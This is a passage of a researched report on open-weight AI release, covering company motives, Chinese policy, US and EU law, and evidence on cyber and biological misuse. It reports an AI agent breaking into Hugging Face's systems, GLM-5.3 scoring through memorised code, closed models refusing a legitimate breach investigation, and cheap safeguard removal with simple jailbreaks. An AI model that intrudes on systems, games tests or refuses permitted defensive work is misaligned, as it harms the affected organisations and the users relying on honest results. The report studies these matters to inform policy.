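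李 reported that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance. Distillation probably helped some Chinese developers catch up faster, but they also have skilled engineers, substantial computing power and their own methods. If so, stopping distillation would lengthen their lag but not end the releases.

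Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows how much having several routes to the same capability shortens the wait for it. Suppose theft, distillation and a rival's release would each, on its own, take an average of three years to give someone the equivalent of a withheld model. If the routes are independent and each one's chance of succeeding stays constant over time, their rates add, and the average wait for the first success is one year. Blocking distillation completely would extend that to 18 months.

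## Who gained from releasing weights, and what did governments encourage?

Companies that published their weights gave up the chance to charge for every copy of a model that had cost millions of dollars or more to train, but most expected to benefit in other ways. By 2025 the American and Chinese governments were both encouraging such releases.

### What companies hoped to gain

A free model can hurt a rival that charges for a similar one. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter explaining the release of Llama 3.1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so it lost less by giving them away than a closed developer would. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI, because Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist*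 (2024), doubters suspected a more aggressive motive, believing that Meta had started late and wanted to disrupt a field that others were leading.

The Llama 2 licence gives the doubters some support. Its limit of 700 million monthly users affected hardly anyone except Meta's largest rivals, and its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models also hindered competitors. Meta would have had little reason to add either condition if it had only wanted Llama to become a common standard.

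In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). On a call with investors the same day, he also wondered whether publishing very large models would mainly help competitors. Either concern could explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark the following April, and why it now publishes one model while withholding a stronger one.

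Companies also hoped that open models would attract developers and staff. Zuckerberg noted in his letter that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because suppliers adopted them as a standard. He had told investors in February 2024 that open work helped Meta recruit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made a similar argument in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought secrecy would protect a company only briefly in a fast-moving field and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He believed DeepSeek lost little by publishing and gained respect that attracted talented people. He promised that DeepSeek would not become a closed company, and it has since published V3, R1 and V4 Pro.

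Open models attract developers. By the end of 2025, people had uploaded more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. The evidence that open models attract staff is weaker. Luong argues that a popular open model helps a new laboratory find employees, investors and customers, and cites MiniMax, whose shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. But MiniMax also had a popular video generator, so its reputation for openness may not have been all that attracted investors. Meta had the best-known open models in the West and still reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join in 2025.

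Hosting is the most obvious way to earn money from a free model, because few customers want to run a large one themselves. When Mistral announced its first model in September 2023, it said it would also sell versions tuned for business. But other companies can host a free model's weights too, and charge less. Moonshot and Meta now require large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with them. Customers rushed to Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, when nobody else could offer the model, so the rush is little evidence of how well hosting pays once competitors have it.

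A company that is behind its competitors or little known can win trust by releasing its weights. Customers who would not send their records to a new French company, or to any company in China, may still run that company's model on their own servers. Mistral presented its first release as the start of an alternative to an AI "oligopoly". OpenAI needed trust less but faced the same competition. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models that August but kept better ones for paying customers.

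Companies with the best models have generally kept the weights private, while those trying to catch up have released theirs. Alibaba is a partial exception because it withheld Qwen3-Max even though it wasn't leading the field. Zuckerberg predicted in his letter that Llama would become the most advanced model family in the industry from 2025. It did not, so it is unknown whether Meta would have released the weights of a model that was ahead of every rival's.

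### How China supported open models

China's 2017 AI plan already promoted open-source platforms. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, was more specific in its opinions on "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through the economy. It encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to recognise such work by staff. It wanted open-source projects with international influence, described AI as a public good for all humanity, and promised to help developing countries build their own abilities. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for industry that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated, calls for a "globally leading" open ecosystem.

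Much of the Chinese government's money supports AI in general. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half, though the centres there were using only 20–30% of their capacity. The government also subsidises customers' use of models. Closed developers can benefit from both measures, but local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have also spent millions specifically on open-source AI.

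Using Epoch AI's data, Luong counts 32 open Chinese models by 2022 and 337 by 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. A Chinese government office put China's total at 1,509 in July 2025, but totals vary greatly depending on whether each adapted version counts as a new model.

It is hard to say how many of these releases government policy caused. Alibaba published its first Qwen model two years before the AI+ opinions, and DeepSeek released R1 seven months before. Luong does not settle whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. The shortage gives companies a reason to publish apart from policy, because a laboratory that cannot serve many customers loses less when others host its model.

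Luong thinks the larger benefit to China may come from its factories. Manufacturers can adapt small open models cheaply, and using them produces data that could improve the next models. At one plant in Guangdong, AI trained on camera images reduced equipment repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. Luong's argument depends on factories sharing their data, but a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't have to send the developer anything. In 2025, a founder of Z.ai also complained that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered".

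### American companies and "Beijing's AI Playbook"

American businesses started using Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and good enough. According to Luong, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the same index of ability in January 2026, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, had called Qwen "fast and cheap".

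Two House committees opened an investigation in April 2026. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI use had grown from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. The committees published their findings, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November. The table lists the main findings about the three companies they examined, taken from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

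| Company | Chinese models | What the committees found |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts; another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 approved model families | Computing and operating costs reached at least $5,000 for each family |
| Anysphere, maker of the Cursor coding platform | A base model from Moonshot | Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 on it, which the public learned only after an outside developer identified the model |

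Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The figures in the table imply that DoorDash spent at least $125,000 running these models, but none of it went to the companies that made them. The committees pointed out that sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely Americans use Chinese AI. The lack of payment also casts doubt on the idea that popularity brings a developer revenue.

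Downloads are a rough measure of use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading site for open models at 41% over the previous year. The share of use may differ, because one company may download a model once and run it constantly while another downloads several and abandons them. Luong also quotes one venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models.

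The chairmen mainly feared dependence, and evidence from companies only partly supports that fear. DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could stop most other uses almost immediately. A business can also keep running a downloaded model after its developer changes the terms for newer ones. The developer still has influence because customers may want the next version if their competitors have it. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that Chinese licences were becoming stricter for large commercial users and that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

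The committees acknowledged that running the weights on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Their concern about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. They cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Cursor customers who did not know where Composer 2's base model came from could not have considered such findings when they chose it.

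"Beijing's AI Playbook" is a political document as well as an investigation. Both chairmen are Republicans, and the subtitle of the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Some evidence is in a classified annex that the public cannot check. The most reliable part is the companies' own accounts of what they run.

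The claims about Chinese intentions are less well supported. The State Council's text confirms that Beijing wants its open-source projects to have influence abroad. But the committees took their strongest phrase, "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", from researchers at a state academy, and a researcher's description of a strategy is weaker evidence than an order. The committees also cited tenders in which the Chinese military requested DeepSeek's models. The tenders show that the military finds the models useful, but any army can download open weights without the developer's help.

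Chinese commentators responded before the committees finished their inquiry. In August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who said American politicians were using national security to protect leading AI firms from competition. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, called the inquiry interference in normal business decisions that would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The price comparison supports his point about costs. Neither man addressed how buyers could find out which model a product used.

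The committee chairmen made 12 recommendations. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, government contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal uses. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. None of these measures would stop anyone from publishing weights. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American programme to build open-weight models as the first recommendation.

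### What the law allows

Government policy in the United States and Europe has left developers largely free to publish weights. The four main policy texts differ in legal force.

| Text | Approach to open weights | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US NTIA report, July 2024 | Monitor the risks and prepare to act | Advice to government |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Exempts published weights | Still in the regulations as of May 2026, but not enforced |
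| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Encourages release | Policy that places no duties on developers |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Exempts some open models from part of the paperwork | Binding |

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) responded to a request in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to track several indicators, including how long open models take to match closed ones, and to consider limiting access if the risks grew. However, NTIA acknowledged that proof that a kind of model is dangerous might arrive only after somebody has built or released one, when restrictions can no longer affect the copies people already have.

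In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, added an export licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The basic threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. Kaplan's figures suggest that this threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

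Published weights fell outside the rule because American export law generally does not cover published technology. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to give them to the whole world. National Law Review explained that the threshold would also rise with the best open model. If a developer published a model that had taken 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, companies could export any closed model that had taken less. They could also train the open model further and export the result, as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of the original amount. This approach makes sense if the aim is to avoid controlling what foreigners can already get, but it does nothing to restrict the first release.

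Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Commerce Department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, a decision by Congress's auditors, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

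Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers but called for government support for open models. It argued that start-ups could use them without depending on one supplier, that organisations with sensitive data could run them privately, and that American models might become standards abroad. The plan offered help such as better access to computing power for researchers. It also directed officials to test Chinese models for political bias.

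Bills pending in Congress in December 2026 would let officials block dangerous frontier models. That power could cover open-weight releases unless the final wording exempted them. A ban on publishing weights would raise some free-speech questions that courts left unsettled in the encryption cases.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four texts that requires anything of open-weight developers. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. Developers must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who use a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties if they also publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Under the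 Commission's guidelines, licences that allow only research or limit the number of users do not qualify for the exemption, so a licence like Llama 2's would not qualify.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or not. Kimi K2.5 would fall below that threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, but the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its abilities warrant it. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though that would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

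### Openness as a principle

Many people who support open weights argue that a few closed suppliers would charge too much and shut out newcomers. NTIA found that open models let less wealthy developers take part and spread control of the market more widely. For example, Anysphere, which makes Cursor, could start from Moonshot's model and, by its own account, match leading American systems at a lower price.

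The objection is that free models can also destroy competition. A start-up that needs to sell its model cannot easily compete with one that Meta funds from advertising or that a government subsidises. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told Smalley that China was using state money in this way to eliminate competitors. This could eventually harm customers if the subsidised companies raised their prices, though anyone could still use and host the versions already published.

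Zuckerberg compared open models to Linux, the free operating system, and argued that they would be safer because more people could examine them. Outsiders can run more kinds of test on a model when they have its weights. But nobody can read billions of weights line by line, as programmers can read Linux's source code. Developers also seldom publish their training data, and without it, outsiders who find a fault may be unable to tell whether someone put it there deliberately.

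Supporters say open weights give poorer countries access to a technology they could not afford to develop and that no foreign supplier can cut off. China's State Council makes a similar case when it calls AI a public good. Critics reply that hardware and electricity remain expensive, and that a country using foreign models still depends on someone else for the next one. The costs are less of a problem for small models, some of which can run on a phone. The dependence on foreign developers would remain even if every developer published its weights.

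The most general argument for open weights is that nobody should have to trust a few companies or governments with so powerful a technology. Even well-meaning owners can make mistakes, change their policies or come under political pressure. On this view, wide access protects people because those who object to an owner's decisions can keep using the model without permission. Critics usually answer that open weights give criminals and hostile governments the same independence. Zuckerberg expected large institutions to keep such groups in check because the institutions could run the same models on far more computers. His answer assumes that computing power will remain concentrated, so people would still have to depend on large institutions, which is what advocates of this argument want to avoid.

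## Did withholding prevent harm, and has open release caused it?

A criminal who uses a downloaded model has not necessarily gained anything from its release. The same person might have managed with a search engine, an older model or a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. Researchers therefore try to estimate a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted anyone assessing an open model to take six steps:

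1. Say who might misuse the model, for what purpose and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of that harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the harm worse than existing tools do, including closed models.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the extra harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

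Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse, from fraudulent emails to biological weapons, against these steps. Most left out some steps, and the group concluded that research could not yet establish how much risk open models added. They reached firmer views on two dangers. They saw little added risk from models that find software flaws, because attackers already had automatic tools and defenders could use the models too. They were more worried about nonconsensual sexual images, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

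Those judgements concerned models such as Llama 2, which could do little serious hacking. Open models have since become much better at it, so how much a new release adds now depends heavily on which earlier model it is compared with. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32% when government testers ran it, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for its own GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 added 8 percentage points to the score of the best open model already available, and GLM-5.3 added another 22. GLM-5.3's gain rises to 30 points if the baseline is GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had released only about ten weeks earlier.

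### What the best open models can do

An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a software flaw. Building an exploit takes different skills from finding a flaw, and Anthropic was more worried about models' ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), explains that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at combining the parts of an attack into a complete chain.

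The American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The second is the simulated company network that the UK institute had used to test GLM-5.2.

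| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Not listed | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | Not listed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench entirely through partial progress and never gained full control of a target. It did complete a whole simulated network attack once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

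The testers again turned off the closed models' external safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get past. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards, the practical gap is smaller than in the table.

GLM-5.3 was released a month later and did much better. Anthropic's researchers gave it and Mythos Preview the same tests, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, of 100 tasks drawn from widely used open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test.

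The success rates on ExploitBench were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Four successes against six are also too few to tell the models apart. The tests therefore support the claim that the two models were similar at building exploits, but not that either could build them reliably. In a less formal trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

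Fasano and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's tests, also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulations. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison favors Anthropic's own product, but other testers had similar experiences with GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

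Irregular also found that memorisation may have inflated some of GLM-5.3's scores. When it hid flaws in open-source programs and tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them, the model often recalled the original code from its training. This recall contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, but it would not help an attacker find an unknown flaw in a company's private software. Irregular had seen closed models recall code in the same way, so memorisation may inflate their scores too, without changing which model is ahead.

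### Where the committees' claims came from

The two House committees that investigated Chinese models used these findings in November. The foreword to their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, says that an American developer found the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. The foreword does not name the developer, but the month and the findings match the post that Fasano and colleagues published on 29 September.

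The committees also cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology's ranking of GLM-5.3, from CAISI's assessment of 17 September. That ranking compares GLM-5.3 with other open models and is separate from the claim a competitor made about Mythos Preview. In another government assessment, on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Both assessments confirm a large advance, but neither establishes whether the model had caught up with Mythos Preview.

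According to the foreword, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200. Both figures are tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

The committees concluded more broadly that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But Barry's October estimate of the gap for Epoch AI, based on an index of several cybersecurity tests, was still six to seven months. The committees' evidence is stronger for building exploits than for cybersecurity as a whole.

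### How long did the lead times last?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, and the Brown University students published a model of the same size 189 days later, on 22 August. That lead of a little over six months is within Shevlane's estimate of four to seven months. OpenAI published its own full version 75 days after the students published theirs, and by then withholding it could achieve little.

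The calculation for Mythos Preview starts in April 2026 and depends on which open model counts as its equivalent. SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed in its headline that GLM-5.2, from June, had matched it at finding bugs. But the independent test SecureWorld cited compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and covered only one kind of website flaw. GLM-5.2 scored roughly 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, against 32–37% for Claude Code. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos Preview more broadly, but this is hard to accept because GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's second test of exploits.

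| Withheld model | Equivalent, and the basis for the comparison | Weights available | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Brown students' copy, by size | 22 August 2019 | 189 days |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, by Z.ai's claims about finding bugs | 16 June 2026 | About 7 to 11 weeks |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, by Anthropic's tests of building exploits | Late August 2026 | About 4 to 5 months |
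| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None by October, by Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | Not yet | More than 5 months |

Four to five months is the best estimate, because Anthropic's comparison is the most relevant to the danger that led it to restrict the model. Epoch AI's result suggests a longer gap of six to seven months. Counting back that far from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Irregular's results give the longer estimate some support. Irregular saw GLM-5.3 as following a progression that closed models began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders.

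These results can all be correct. Z.ai's model might have caught up at building exploits but remained worse at carrying out a long attack across a network. People defending browsers would then have had about four months to prepare, and people defending company networks would have had longer.

The two lead times also reflect different decisions. OpenAI later published GPT-2's weights and could have done so in February, so its refusal accounts for nearly all of the 189 days. Anthropic already kept the weights of its Claude models private. Without the restriction, it would presumably have sold customers access to Mythos Preview through its own service, where it could watch for abuse. The restriction kept those customers from using the model, but Z.ai's progress determined when anyone could download something similar.

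### Recorded misuse

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during GPT-2's staged release, so nobody can point to a particular harm that the 189 days prevented.

The most serious case involving a recent open model is a series of attacks on South Korean banks, which came to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed personal data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). Shinhan's exposed data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

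Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese AI tool that can automate much of the work of testing networks for weaknesses. Security companies run such tests with a client's permission. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the American security firm CrowdStrike found the attacker had also used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code. In their foreword, the House committees call the attacks "an early warning" about Chinese open-weight models.

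The attacker used GLM-5.3, which had been available to download for about a month, but also used xAI's Grok and Anthropic's programming tool. The list of products does not show which model the attacker used to find a way into each bank, or whether the attack could have succeeded without the open models. It also does not show that publishing the weights was necessary, since the attacker could have used Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models through those companies' online services.

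The attacks are good evidence that AI, including open-weight models, took part in a crime with many victims. They are much weaker evidence of marginal risk. Stronger evidence would identify a step that the attacker could not have completed with other tools. CrowdStrike believes the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but nobody had identified the person or group as of early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

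Criminals had shown interest in open models before the bank attacks. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that people on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Such discussions are not evidence of successful attacks. Baker also thought that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found was poor, and that criminals did not yet have the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

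Closed models have also contributed to harm. Anthropic has reported that attackers used its models in a spying campaign. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Keeping weights private does not prevent harm that a developer causes with its own systems.

However, comparing incident counts would be misleading. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for abuse and publish what it finds. When a criminal runs a downloaded model on private machines, no provider has a record, and investigators may never learn that AI was involved. The known cases therefore probably understate misuse of open models more than misuse of closed ones.

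### Biological risk

Studies of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon have mostly measured knowledge or written plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND, compared teams that used the internet alone with teams that also had language models. It reported no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, as judged by experts.

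That year, OpenAI gave similar questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some in each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so GPT-4 may have had no effect.

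Both studies made the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues wanted, but they tested closed models that are now obsolete. OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss-120b is more relevant to open release. The model scored high, but no higher than Chinese models that anyone could already download, so its marginal risk on that test was small. The test also consisted of answering questions, which is much easier than doing the work in a laboratory.

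There is no known biological attack in which an open model was important. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack might happen. These are forecasts, so they cannot show that open weights have already done harm.

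A low count of past attacks provides little reassurance about a rare disaster. If a release created a 1% chance each year of a serious biological attack, there would still be about a 95% chance of seeing none in five years (0.99^5). Researchers need to test how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, because waiting for victims would be slow and unacceptable.

### Open models as a defence

Hugging Face also provides the clearest example of an open model helping a defender. When the company investigated a breach, closed models refused to help, so it used the open model GLM-5.2. Investigators have to examine an attacker's code and commands, and automatic safeguards may misclassify this work as preparing an attack. An organisation in an emergency cannot always wait for a provider to approve an exception.

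Graphistry, a security company, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who wanted something close to a frontier model for security work. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, and that a few closed suppliers should not decide who gets them.

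The need is real, because volunteers maintain many of the programs that large companies depend on. But Z.ai has not shown how many flaws these volunteers have repaired with its model. The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can be better for a defender than a stronger closed one that will not answer. How often this happens is unknown, and companies seldom publicise the attacks they stop.

The organisations that received Mythos Preview have published more about what they did with it. Anthropic says they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collected some of their reports. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered the model as good as elite human researchers, though it did not discover new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's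 testing in under three weeks.

These reports are the best evidence that the lead time was useful, but they do not measure how much harm it prevented. A vulnerability remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it. Palo Alto Networks' report also covered several frontier models, including OpenAI's, so its gains did not come from Mythos Preview alone.

### Is a short delay worth having?

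Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the time before open models catch up is valuable if defenders use it. In *The Defender's Window*, he writes that earlier in 2026 OpenAI had begun giving only trusted defenders access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. He expected open models to follow within months and urged companies to check their most exposed systems immediately, work through known flaws and use AI to review new code before deploying it.

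Brockman's argument depends on repairs lasting longer than the lead time. A company that fixes a flaw in July is still safe from attacks on that flaw in September, when attackers have better tools. He also expects AI to help programmers write more secure software and prove mathematically that parts of it are safe. If he is right, a few months' head start could have lasting benefits, as a browser repair does in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis.

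Brockman gives the example of his own website, where a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and repaired them in about an hour. This shows how quickly someone can fix a simple site, but a bank with thousands of old systems would need much longer. Because the model was available to any customer, the example supports giving defenders access more than restricting it.

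*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* dates Brockman's post to 17 August, less than two weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. An organisation that had no earlier access to a strong model and began work after reading the post had almost no head start. Brockman's company sells the tools he recommends, though he also advises readers to consider competitors' products.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, objects to restricting the models at all. He published *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* about a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June. He argues that attackers who use a closed model risk leaving a record of their methods and targets with a company that works to catch them. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers could run it privately. He thought it made little sense to keep defenders from using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could monitor, while attackers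 had a capable model that nobody could monitor.

Saxe also believed that defenders had so far fixed the flaws AI found much faster than attackers had exploited new ones. He wanted the best models to reach security teams and the companies that make their products, even if some attackers also got them. He thought the main danger was that defenders would adopt AI too slowly.

He probably overestimated GLM-5.2. He cited people who thought it nearly equal to Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI (2026) found its cybersecurity skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. A reader of his post pointed out that criminals would struggle to run large models themselves, and would again risk being monitored if they rented them from another company. His warning became more accurate two months later, with GLM-5.3. His claim that defenders could not use Mythos Preview was also too broad, since it was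 true of most organisations but not of Anthropic's partners, who were using it to find flaws.

An invented example shows what Brockman and Saxe disagree about. Suppose 100 organisations each need three months to secure their systems with a strong model, and an open equivalent appears after four months. If the developer gives only 20 of them access, those 20 finish in time, but the other 80 can't start until the open model appears, when attackers can start too. If the developer offers a monitored service to everyone, all 100 can finish in time, but some attackers may get past the safeguards before they do.

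Rules separating South Korean banks' networks from the outside also made it harder for the banks to use AI in their defence. Financial authorities began considering looser rules only after the attacks. Without a rule change, offering the banks a better model earlier would have achieved little.

The choice between the two policies depends partly on how well a closed service can distinguish attackers from defenders. Anthropic's tests, in which simple tricks failed against Claude, make Saxe's proposal for wider access look safer. But the closed models that Hugging Face tried refused to help it, even though it was a legitimate defender.

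## Where has restraint taken hold since 2020?

Since 2020, the companies with the strongest AI models have usually kept the weights private and disclosed less about how they trained the models. In 2026, some also limited who could use their best models for hacking, and a Chinese company briefly held back weights it had promised to publish. Much of this was also good for business, so the cases in which a company gave something up are the most informative.

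### GPT-3 and the decline in disclosure

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened a paid service two weeks later, with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021. OpenAI said it withheld the weights because sales would fund its research, few people could afford to run such a large model, and it could cut off customers who misused a service. Microsoft, a major investor, got an exclusive licence to the underlying model in September 2020.

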